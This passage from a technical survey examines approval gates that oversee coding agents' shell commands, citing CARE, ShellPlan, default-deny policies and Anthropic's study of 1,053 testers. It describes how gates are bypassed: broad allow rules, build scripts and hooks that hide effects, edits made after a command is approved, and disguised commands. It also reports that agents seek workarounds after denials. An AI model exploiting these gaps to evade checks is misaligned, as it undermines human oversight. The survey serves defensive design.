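PaSh assumes these descriptions are correct. When it has no description of a command, or can't tell whether a variable would change the command's class, it leaves that part of the script unchanged, so at worst the script runs no faster. An equally cautious gate would keep interrupting its user, who may then start approving commands without reading them.

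*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates the work. It uses a language model only to read a program's manual and list its options and the types of their arguments. Caruca then generates commands from the list and runs them in a sandbox, with each path pointing to a file, a directory or nothing. It records the system calls and file changes, and derives rules from them.

The number of possible commands grows quickly with the number of options a program accepts. For `rm`, which deletes files, Caruca generates 8,749,056 combinations of command and starting state, even though it uses at most four options per command. That limit is reasonable, because 99.998% of the commands in a large collection of GitHub scripts had four options or fewer. Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's results with earlier handwritten descriptions of 60 commands, and Caruca was correct for 59. In a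 larger set of 120 commands, it produced at least a partial description within an hour for 103.

These descriptions come from tests, so they can miss behaviour that no test triggered. Caruca also never varies the environment variables, which can change what a program does. An occasional omission is tolerable when speeding up scripts or finding bugs, but it could cause a false negative in a gate.

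### How CARE combines the evidence

Liu and colleagues built CARE, a gate that uses a syntax tree and a table of programs. They tested it on the same commands as the text patterns and the model judge in their comparison.

CARE first *normalises* the command by removing wrappers, simplifying quotation marks, and undoing some simple kinds of encoding and disguise. It uses fixed rules and does not run anything. It keeps the original text so that later steps can check both versions.

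CARE then parses the result and calculates four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it rates | Lowest values | Highest value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The kind of program and its options | 0.00 for a program that only reads | 1.00 for a destructive one | 0.3 |
| Path | The files the command names, and whether it reads or writes them | 0.00 for the workspace | 1.00 for a disk device | 0.3 |
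| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | 0.00 for no match | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Structure | The riskiest construct in the tree | 0.00 for no risky construct | 1.00 for a pipe into an interpreter | 0.1 |

The semantic score comes from a table of about 250 program names in nine risk classes. Programs that write local files start at 0.15 and programs that fetch data from the network at 0.40. Risky options or targets raise the score. Seven sub-tables cover programs with both harmless and harmful uses, such as `find`. A program that isn't in the table gets a moderate score, whereas Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before running it unless a rule allows it.

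CARE's path score is the highest value among the files a command names. Reading an ordinary file in `/etc`, where Linux keeps its system settings, scores 0.10, but writing there scores 0.70. Secret keys score at least 0.85 whether read or written, since reading one can expose it. The pattern score also depends on where a pattern came from. Patterns from MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques get full weight, and those Liu and colleagues added get a weight of 0.60.

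CARE adds the scores up:

total = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15, refuses one with a total of 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as unclear. If the parser fails on a command that contains a high-risk word, CARE refuses the command without calculating a total.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a developer's command that uses `rsync` to copy a finished build to another machine. The command gets a semantic score of 0.40 because it uses the network, and a score of 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. The other two scores are zero, so the weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal.

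CARE sends an unclear command to a language model unless one of three signs already justifies refusing it: a strong match with a catalogued pattern, a write to a protected path or any use of a secret path, or a high semantic score in a high-risk class. The model receives the command, the total and the reasons for it, with instructions to return "dangerous" if in doubt. In the `rsync` case it returned "safe", and the command ran.

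### What CARE catches and misses

Liu and colleagues tuned the weights and thresholds on 1,313 commands that weren't in the main test, and kept commands from the same template on the same side of that divide. They summarise the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of blocked commands that are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous commands that the gate blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

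| | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |

The F1 score understates the problem of missed attacks because CARE's precision of about 98% raises it. CARE's recall was 75.91%. It caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and missed 53, a false-negative rate of 24.09%. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 harmless ones.

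The model contributed little here. Of 117 unclear commands, CARE refused 94 outright and sent 23 to the model, which refused 20 and allowed three. Those three were harmless, so false positives fell from six to three, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate trial that ran attack commands in a container, the version without the model allowed less harm.

The three commands the model allowed were all `rsync` transfers to other machines. They were ordinary work, and each had an external side effect. CARE rates how harmful a command looks, and network contact is only one part of that. All three would be misses for a gate meant to stop every external side effect.

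Liu and colleagues also sorted the dangerous commands into rough families. The family they call workspace escape is the closest to the question of external side effects, and CARE did worst on it, catching 62.5% of 80 commands. Of CARE's 53 misses, 30 were in this family. CARE caught 92.1% of the commands that targeted credentials, where the purpose is often clear from the path.

Liu and colleagues removed one score at a time from the version without the model. F1 fell by 26.68 percentage points without the semantic table, 16.95 without the path score, 9.50 without the patterns, and 1.79 without the syntax tree. On these commands, information about programs improved F1 far more than information about syntax. The weights may explain part of the gap, because the syntax tree score can add at most 0.1 to the total and each of the other scores can add 0.3.

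When CARE runs without the model, reducing its lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raises recall to 96.82% and the false-positive rate to 23.10%. The change blocks 46 more dangerous commands and 70 more harmless ones. All of these commands scored between 0.10 and 0.15, so CARE gives many dangerous commands nearly the same total score as harmless ones.

CARE interfered little with routine work. On 300 everyday tasks, an agent solved 57.00% with CARE and 57.33% without a gate, and CARE refused one command. However, 299 of the 329 harmless commands in the main test came from a collection that pairs shell commands with English descriptions, and only 30 were typical developer commands such as installs and builds. The false-positive rate may therefore differ for the longer command lines that agents write.

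The results were weaker on dangerous commands from other sources, each paired with an equal number of harmless ones.

| Dangerous commands | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 disguised commands | 88.62% | 11.60% |
| 69 from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of misusable programs | 68.91% | 13.04% |
| 123 from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks | 66.33% | 8.13% |

CARE caught about nine in ten of the disguised commands, which suggests that normalisation works, though the test used only 50 commands, each in five disguises. The figures for the other two sets imply a recall of about 59% and 54%. On the Exploit-DB commands, the 22 simple text patterns scored an F1 of 81.52%, better than CARE, because published attacks tend to repeat the same phrases. The false-positive rate was also roughly ten times higher than in the main test, so a developer who adopted CARE's table and thresholds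 unchanged couldn't rely on the headline figures.

### What a formal analysis can guarantee

CARE's total is a heuristic, and Liu and colleagues present it as one. Some academic work on the shell aims for proof instead. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which covers scripts that extend what an agent can do, calls an analysis *sound* if it never misses an effect the script can produce, even if it also reports some the script can't.

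If *E* is the set of effects a script can produce and *Ê* is the set the analysis reports, the analysis is sound when *E* ⊆ *Ê*. If a gate permits the effects in a set *C* and *Ê* ⊆ *C*, then *E* ⊆ *C*, so the gate can run the script. The analysis finds *Ê* without running anything, using summaries instead of actual values. It might replace a file path with a pattern that covers every path the script could use, and a network address with a pattern of host names.

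An analysis can easily be sound if it over-reports side effects. For `make test`, a sound analysis of the command alone has to report that anything could happen, so the gate has to stop the command. Even with access to the makefile, no analysis can predict exactly what every possible program will do.

A sound analysis also needs an exact account of the shell. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents one called Smoosh. It defines mathematically what the shell does at each small step and also runs as a working shell, so the definition could be tested. Smoosh passed all 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that don't depend on language or region.

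Among the established shells, Bash failed four of the tests in its strict mode and eight outside it, and dash, Debian's default shell for scripts, failed 20. A gate that follows the standard perfectly can therefore still misread a command where the real shell departs from the standard. The standard also leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in it.

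Smoosh can also step through a script in a simulated system, which is closer to what a gate needs. In this mode it follows a single path through the script, tracks files but not their contents, and can't run other programs. It can show how the shell would expand a line, but most side effects come from the programs the shell starts.

*Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) combined a model of the shell with a table of programs. Debian packages contain 28,814 scripts, nearly all in POSIX shell, that run with full administrator rights when somebody installs or removes the software. The researchers translated scripts into a simpler language with exact rules. They also wrote logical formulas for what each command does to the file system under each option, with separate formulas for success and failure. A program then combined the formulas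 to relate the files before a script runs to the files afterwards.

Without running the script, the analysis showed that one package's installation script fails if a certain settings file is a directory, because the script tries to delete it with plain `rm`, which doesn't remove directories. The method uncovered more than 150 violations of Debian's rules, and according to *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, a later account of the project, developers have fixed over two thirds of them.

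Becker and colleagues' results depend on no other process interfering while a script runs, the package's files and dependencies being in place, and the shell following the standard. They tested the translation into the simpler language but couldn't prove it correct. The translator also rejected 23% of the scripts, some because they contained wildcards. They set out to find bugs because they considered a real Unix system too complex to model completely. A bug report is useful even if the model is imperfect, because someone can try to reproduce the bug, but a script with no reported bugs could still contain one.

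Those assumptions hold less well on an agent's machine than in a Debian installation. Editors, servers and the agent's own background jobs may change files while a command runs, and agents routinely use wildcards.

### Running the parsed plan instead of the text

Li's gate, ShellPlan, removes one of these assumptions. It accepts a strict subset of Bash and parses each command once, into a plan that lists the programs to start and their arguments. It checks the arguments against specifications of what each program may do and refers anything they don't cover to a person. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs itself, so a shell can't reparse the text and interpret it differently.

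Li proved that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has approved, and that the programs started and files touched stay within limits, provided the specifications are correct and other stated assumptions hold. The proof assumes that the environment variables the agent inherits and the system's own programs can be trusted. ShellPlan isn't designed to stop an approved command from reading files outside the workspace. In tests, it let through none of 4,174 attack cases.

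Agents can fail harmless tasks when their commands fall outside the subset. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without a gate. The smaller models accounted for most of this drop, and the six strongest completed all 36 of their standard development tasks.

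## Interpreters, build tools and settings: effects the command text does not show

ShellPlan, the gate that runs its own parsed plan, can guarantee that `make test` starts `make` with the single argument `test`, but it can't determine from those two words whether the tests will contact a server. Any gate that reads only the command line has this problem, however well it parses.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, ran `npm run build` in two copies of a JavaScript project with the same settings file. In one copy, the build script wrote a file. In the other, it wrote the file and then sent a network request to a test address on the same machine. A policy that permits file writes and forbids network contact should allow the first build and block the second, but the two commands are identical.

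They also proved the general result. Let *I* be the information available to a gate when it decides, and let *F* be its decision rule. If *I*₁ = *I*₂ for two commands, then *F*(*I*₁) = *F*(*I*₂). If the policy requires different decisions for them, the gate gets at least one wrong. Deciding at random can spread the errors between the two cases but can't remove them. The remedy is therefore to let the gate read more than the command.

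### Scripts run by an interpreter

An *interpreter* is a program, such as Python or a shell, that runs code supplied as text or in a file. The side effects of `python report.py` depend on the code in `report.py`, which a gate can usually read before allowing the command. A twenty-line script that reads a table and prints a total is easy to judge.

Longer scripts are harder to check, since most import other files and libraries that the gate also has to read. A script can also take an address from its input or build further code while it runs, and then that address or code isn't in the file. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on malicious Python packages, lists code built at run time among the things static analysis can't handle. If another command pipes code to the interpreter, the gate can't read that code until the command has run.

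### Build and test tools

With build tools, a command's effect depends on more files. To classify `npm run build`, a gate has to find the command listed under `build` in the project's `package.json`, then read whatever script that command starts. Test tools can run code in a test file when they load it, before any test begins. These files are normally in the workspace, so the gate can read them once it has worked out which ones matter.

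That can be slow work even for a person. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied files that a reviewer might approve before a project deploys or publishes something. Most were workflows, which list commands for an automation service to run. For each file, Hossen tried to identify every file in the repository that determines the outcome. An audit of 30 draft lists confirmed 8, corrected 12 and excluded 10, including 7 that Hossen couldn't complete. The 20 finished lists had between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

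### Package managers

`npm install` downloads the libraries a JavaScript project depends on, so a gate that checks only for network contact can assume the command will make it. The command's other effects are harder to predict because packages can include scripts that run during installation, and the packages may not be on the machine yet. The gate could download and inspect them first, but that would require the same network contact it is supposed to allow or block.

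A change to npm makes the question easier. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that `npm install` would no longer run dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. The list of allowed packages is in `package.json`, where a gate can read it. Version 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). A gate's table of programs needs separate entries for `npm install` before and after version 12. The change doesn't restrict the project's own build script, so it wouldn't help with the two copies of `npm run build`.

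### Environment variables, settings and hooks

Some commands run no project code, but their effects depend on something outside the command text. For example, `git fetch` contacts the server specified in the repository's settings. Gregory's *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*, an engineer's account of working with Claude Code, gives the example of `psql`, a database client. Running it on the team's test database is an expected part of development, but running it on another database might be alarming. An environment variable or a settings file can determine which database it uses.

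A gate on the same machine can read most of this before the command runs, including the variables that the shell will pass on. But it needs a list of the variables and files that each program reads. Caruca, which tests programs to find out what they do, wouldn't provide that list because it never varies the environment.

A repository's hooks can also change what a command does, since Git can run one whenever somebody makes a commit. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), which classifies failures in agents' approval systems, includes cases where an approved command runs unchanged but a hook, or a different program with the same name, alters its effect. A gate can look for hooks and read them, but it then has to assess a script.

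### How much a gate gains by reading the project

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this extra reading helps. They sorted effects into six classes, including starting a process, changing a file and contacting the network. They counted the runs with at least one effect that a gate could not have listed beforehand.

| What the gate knows | Runs with a missed effect, of 111 | Of the 11 in public projects |
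|---|---|---|
| Only the effects stated in the approval request | 40 | 10 |
| Also what such commands generally do | 17 | 2 |
| Also the project's scripts and settings | 13 | 0 |

General knowledge of commands made the biggest difference. The two public-project runs it didn't cover were calls to a documentation tool, and a settings file showed the tool was on a remote server. The other 100 runs used test projects built for the study, so the totals don't show how often ordinary commands have hidden effects.

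The table shows what a gate could have predicted, based on analysis done after the runs. For a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues stopped changing their prediction program and applied it to 18 workflows from projects not used to develop it, 17 of which ran. The program predicted an average of 77.0% of a workflow's effects from the command alone and 92.6% when it also had the project's files. Precision was 94.1% in both cases, and the number of workflows predicted exactly rose from nine to 13 with the files.

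The improvement came with many more interruptions. A gate using these predictions triggered an extra approval request in 17 of the 18 workflows, and in nine of those the run had no class of effect beyond those the command alone suggested. In a later analysis of the same data, a narrower rule triggered requests in only seven of the 18. Seven workflows had effects that the command alone had not revealed, and the narrower rule failed to flag two of them.

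The classes are also too coarse for a gate that checks for external side effects. A correct prediction of "network" partly establishes whether a command has such an effect, but "file" covers changes both inside and outside the workspace.

In the `npm run build` example, reading the build script was enough to tell the two copies apart. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the network version in five ways. Their gate blocked three and allowed two.

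### Rice's theorem

A better reader would presumably have caught those two scripts, but no reader can judge every script correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, so the property is called *undecidable*.

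Strictly, the theorem concerns the results a program computes from its inputs, and opening a network connection is a side effect. The same argument works for side effects, though. Suppose somebody had a checker that could read any script, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the script will open a network connection. Take any program *a* that only calculates, and any input *i*, and write a script *t* with two steps:

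1. Run *a* on *i*.
2. When *a* finishes, open a network connection.

The script *t* opens a connection if and only if *a* finishes on *i*, so the checker's answer about *t* would settle whether *a* finishes. This is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state a machine might reach, but there are far too many states to do this in practice.

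The theorem rules out only a checker that is correct for all programs and always answers yes or no. A sound check can also answer "unknown". It reports "no connection" only when it can prove that, and the gate sends the unknown cases to a person. The check's usefulness depends on how many real scripts it can settle, which the theorem does not determine. Many scripts copy a few files or add up a column, and a competent programmer can judge them at a glance.

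Developers can also accept only a subset of the shell language, as ShellPlan does with Bash. For an agent's everyday commands, missing files and values that only exist at run time are probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

### The precedent of malware analysis

Virus scanners had the same limit two decades ago. Most searched for known sequences of bytes, while researchers were building detectors that analysed what a program would do. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that malware writers could disguise programs from these newer detectors too. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough and needed to be complemented by dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs.

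Later work has largely supported them. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) describes dynamic analysis as still the main basis of automated malware analysis. Static analysis remains in use because it is fast and does not require running the suspect program. *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a static detector, caught 89.13% of malicious programs from a collection outside its training data. However, it can't observe behaviour that arises only at run time, such as the actions of code that a program downloads later. *PyFEX* (2026) reports that static tools struggled with malicious Python packages whose harmful behaviour appeared only when the packages ran. Dynamic analysis also has limits, and *CHASE* mentions its cost and the problem of programs that delay their harmful actions.

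This history is a fair warning about an agent under an attacker's influence, but honest mistakes are easier to detect than it suggests, because nobody has disguised an ordinary build script. A command gate can also ask for approval whenever it can't read some code. A virus scanner can do this less freely, because plenty of legitimate software is compressed or obfuscated.

### Files that change after the check

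Even if a gate reads every relevant file and judges them all correctly, its verdict applies only to the files as they were when it read them. Security researchers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) define it for agents as a change in the environment between the step that checks something and the step that relies on it. They found an opening for such a change in 56 of 66 multi-step tasks, though these involved areas such as banking and messaging, not shells. Rashidi attributes the problem more broadly to authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

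Hossen examined ordinary development in the histories of the 20 repositories and found 542 commits that changed at least one file the approved run reads. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same. A gate that compared only that file with a stored fingerprint would have missed those 296, and an allow rule that matches command text would have missed all 542.

The 54.6% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 35.6% to 70.6%, and one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Hossen also chose projects in which the approved file depends on others, so the figure doesn't apply to repositories in general.

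Coding agents widen the gap between a command's text and its effects because they edit files themselves. Gregory points out that an agent allowed to edit a project's files and run its usual development commands can often run anything. A test command is meant to run the project's code, so this is hardly a fault in the tools. Gregory expects agents to cause unwanted effects this way less often than through a direct command, but found no good way to measure the difference.

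The two permissions can also last for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic, choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code permanently approves a shell command in that project, but approves file edits only until the session ends. Permission to run the tests therefore remains in force after the tests have changed.

Some products protect the files most likely to change what a command does. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists `package.json`, build settings and Git's directory among the files an agent can't edit by default without approval. Anthropic says that Claude Code also has protected paths and, in most modes, doesn't automatically approve writes to them. But a developer can't protect every source and test file this way without interrupting the agent's main work. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* also warns that VS Code's check on sensitive edits doesn't guarantee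 protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

Hossen proposes tying an approval to the contents of all the files a run reads. The gate stores a fingerprint of these files and requires new approval if any of them changes. The approval is sound if the fingerprint covers every file the run is configured to read, and exact if it also covers no others. The gate must also run the same version of the files that it checked. In the 20 repositories, about one commit in ten would have required new approval.

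Finding *A* is the hard part. When Hossen had Codex and Claude Code produce such fingerprints, 59 of the 62 fingerprints covered every relevant file. But 16 attempts at one cloud deployment produced five different sets of files, and two attempts left out every file describing the cloud resources. Hossen therefore advises against relying on the agent's list alone. The gate could instead use a list produced by the deployment tool or declared in the repository.

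For a coding agent's test command, this method would interrupt far more often than one commit in ten. The files in *A* include the code under test, which the agent is there to change, so almost every edit would cancel the approval.

### How common broad permission is

Many users have given their agents permission to run nearly anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a Bash allow rule, that "5% allow any shell command outright", and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python "that are essentially equivalent in practice". Rules that allow Python are equivalent because a Python script can start any other program.

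The wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Broad approval rules are easy to create. An example in the Zed code editor's documentation, *tool permissions*, automatically approves npm's install, test and run commands. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a menu where users can approve every command with a given prefix, or all terminal commands, for one session, one project or always. Developers have good reason to use these options because an agent may run the same tests dozens of times in an afternoon.

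Such rules would undermine Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands in place of the user. Claude Code still applies allow rules before the model's review, so a rule allowing all Python commands would let every Python script skip it. Claude Code therefore ignores the broadest rules while auto mode is on. According to Anthropic, these include rules that allow any shell command, any use of a script interpreter, or a package manager's run command. The rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again in other modes.

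Narrower rules, such as one for a code formatter, remain active. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to set aside will be incomplete. A rule's wording does not reliably show how much it permits, because a rule that allows only one exact test command still lets the agent run whatever code is in the tests.

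## Default-deny policies and the people who approve exceptions

A command gate's rules cover only the commands somebody anticipated, so the gate also needs a policy for all the others. A gate that relies on a denylist runs any command that isn't on the list. Under *default deny*, the gate refuses any command that nobody has expressly permitted, or sends it to a person for approval.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called default deny *fail-safe defaults* in 1975, in a list of eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. Under this principle, a protection system should deny access unless specified conditions are met, so its designer has to justify each permission instead of each refusal.

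Saltzer and Schroeder base their argument on how mistakes are discovered. Nobody considers every object in a large system properly. If a harmless program is missing from a list of permitted commands, the gate blocks it and somebody soon complains. But the gate runs a dangerous program that was left off a denylist, and normal use may never reveal the gap. Chen and Lin found such gaps in most of the denylists they examined.

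Default deny protects only against omissions, however. If the author permits something harmful by mistake, the gate runs it just as a denylist would.

### What a permitted command has to guarantee

A default-deny policy is sound if every form of command it permits is harmless with all the arguments the form accepts, in every state the workspace may be in. Let *P* be the set of permitted forms, *A*(*p*) the arguments that form *p* accepts, and *W* the possible states of the workspace, including its settings and environment variables. If *C* is the set of effects the policy tolerates, the condition is:

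effects(*p*, *a*, *w*) ⊆ *C*, for every *p* in *P*, *a* in *A*(*p*) and *w* in *W*

The three commands in `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` meet this condition to different degrees. A rule that permits only `tee log.txt` nearly meets it, because the rule accepts no other arguments and the file is in the workspace if the current directory is. The remaining risk is that `log.txt` is a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another path, and that it points outside the workspace. A rule that permits `tee` with any argument does not meet the condition, because it covers every file the user can write to.

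`git fetch` fails if *C* excludes all network contact. A developer might reasonably add contact with the project's own server to *C*. But the repository's settings determine which server Git contacts, so the rule is sound only while those settings stay the same. Anthropic deals with this in Claude Code's auto mode by trusting only the remote repositories that were in the settings when the session began.

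An exact rule for `make test` fails because *W* includes every version of the makefile and the tests. To make the rule sound, a developer would have to freeze those files or limit what the recipe can do while it runs.

Claude Code's *acceptEdits* mode restricts the arguments instead. It runs seven common file commands without asking, including `rm`, `mv` and `cp`, but only on paths inside the working directories, and it checks where symbolic links lead. This handles external side effects well, but `rm` can still delete uncommitted work in the workspace.

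### Three ways to treat an unlisted command

A gate can refuse an unlisted command, ask a person whether to run it, or let it run inside limits that the operating system enforces. Together, Claude Code and Codex offer all three options.

| Setting | What happens to a command that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The user decides, unless the command is in the built-in read-only set |
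| Claude Code, dontAsk | Claude Code refuses it, unless it is in the read-only set |
| Claude Code, auto | A language model reviews it, unless it only reads |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | It runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the home directory |
| Codex, on-request | It runs in the sandbox, and Codex asks before going beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Codex, granular | As with on-request, but Codex automatically rejects the kinds of request the user has chosen |
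| Codex, never | It runs within whatever limits the sandbox sets, and Codex never asks |

Refusal suits automated jobs because nobody is there to answer an approval request. For these jobs, Anthropic recommends dontAsk, which refuses even commands that match an ask rule. Recent versions of Claude Code do much the same by default in non-interactive runs, denying any call that needs approval unless a rule or program has approved it in advance. In interactive terminal sessions, auto mode is now the built-in default, so a model makes most of the approval decisions that users used to make.

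OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default sandbox for Codex in which commands can write to the workspace but can't use the network. Codex doesn't need a list of harmless commands inside the sandbox, because default deny applies to files and network connections instead of command names. `make test` can run without review, and if the tests try to reach a server, the connection fails or Codex asks for approval.

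Until August 2026, OpenAI kept a list of known-safe read commands for Codex. Under an approval policy called *untrusted*, Codex ran these commands automatically and asked about anything that could change state. Crosley (2026) reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* that version 0.149 removed both the policy and the list. Crosley considers the *on-request* policy less safe than *untrusted* in a writable workspace because it runs commands there without asking, and notes that no remaining setting quite reproduces the old behaviour. Codex still applies strict default deny to projects that a user has marked as untrusted, asking about every command unless a rule allows it.

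### What restrictive policies cost

Saltzer and Schroeder could assume that a wrongly refused person would complain, but an agent mostly doesn't. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. OpenAI similarly says that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A missing permission may then make a run longer and more expensive without anyone learning which permission was missing.

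Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost. They ran 12 coding agents, each a model with its accompanying software, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a terminal. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three policies:

- The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system.
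- The middle policy took away only the administrator rights.
- The strict policy also limited the network to an approved list of domains, made files read-only outside a small set of directories, and blocked any way of regaining privileges.

The approved list had 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the address of the agent's model provider. Davidovich and colleagues didn't add domains that particular tasks needed. The operating system enforced the limits on every program an agent started. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so an agent discovered one only when an operation failed.

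All 12 agents succeeded less often and cost more per task under the strict policy. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate (7.1 percentage points) but the largest increase in average cost per task (167.3%). Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate (18.3 points), and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase (16.0%). Small differences between agents mean little with three attempts per task.

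Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the strict policy forbids. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 remained solvable by finding or writing a permitted solution for each.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
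| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop, 5.6 of the 7.4 points, had appeared once the agents lost administrator rights. The network list, the read-only files and the remaining restrictions together added only 1.8 points to the drop. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict external side effects, but it is an average over tasks that often don't involve the network.

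Agents rarely gave up. Davidovich and colleagues studied two tasks more closely, running each 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strict one. The median cost roughly tripled under the strict policy. They read all 200 restricted runs and attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install it. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

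Success fell mainly on tasks where the policy blocked the usual solution. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strict policy, and the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. The other 32 tasks needed a new solution, and their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An organisation could therefore test a policy against known solutions before letting agents work under it, and add any missing permissions that prove harmless.

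These figures don't transfer directly to a command gate. The operating system blocks a single operation and returns an error without a reason, whereas a gate refuses the whole command, including its harmless parts, but can include a reason. The benchmark also measures only how much restrictions hinder agents, not how much harm they prevent. If a person must review every unlisted command, each workaround probably also adds approval prompts.

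### How often people approve

Asking a person seems to combine the safety of refusal with the convenience of permission. Whether it does depends on how well people answer. Let *a* be the share of dangerous commands that match a permitted form, *q* the share that the gate sends to a person, and *h* the share of those that the person approves. Then:

false-negative rate = *a* + *q* × *h*

If the gate refuses every unlisted command, *q* is zero, and dangerous commands get through only if the list wrongly permits them. If the gate instead sends unlisted commands to a person for approval, the false-negative rate can still be high even with a perfect list, because it then depends on *h*.

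In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through without reviewing each command.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user who objects only to danger will approve 99.9% of prompts. Real users also reject commands because the agent has misunderstood the request or is wasting time, and a 3% rejection rate is compatible with careful reading. Measuring attention requires showing users commands they should refuse.

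Other studies do suggest that attention fades. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. These reports can't show how often review succeeds, because they only cover cases where damage occurred.

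### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

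The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that a tester refused. By subtraction, the tester and auto mode both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
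| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Blocking every command that either tester objected to would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second check by similar people would have added very little.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

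The decline may not be due to fatigue alone. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who immediately approve every command get through more prompts than those who read them, so they may be over-represented among those who reached 50 prompts.

The 13.6% could come from a few consistently careful people or from a large group who are each careful now and then. The difference matters because a developer who reads every prompt may do far better than the average. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person, given that it missed 17% of real overeager actions in their own earlier test.

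The supplied environment probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, because nothing of their own was at risk. They also knew less about the code than a developer usually does. Being watched may have made them more careful. The net effect is hard to estimate, but it would have to be very large to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

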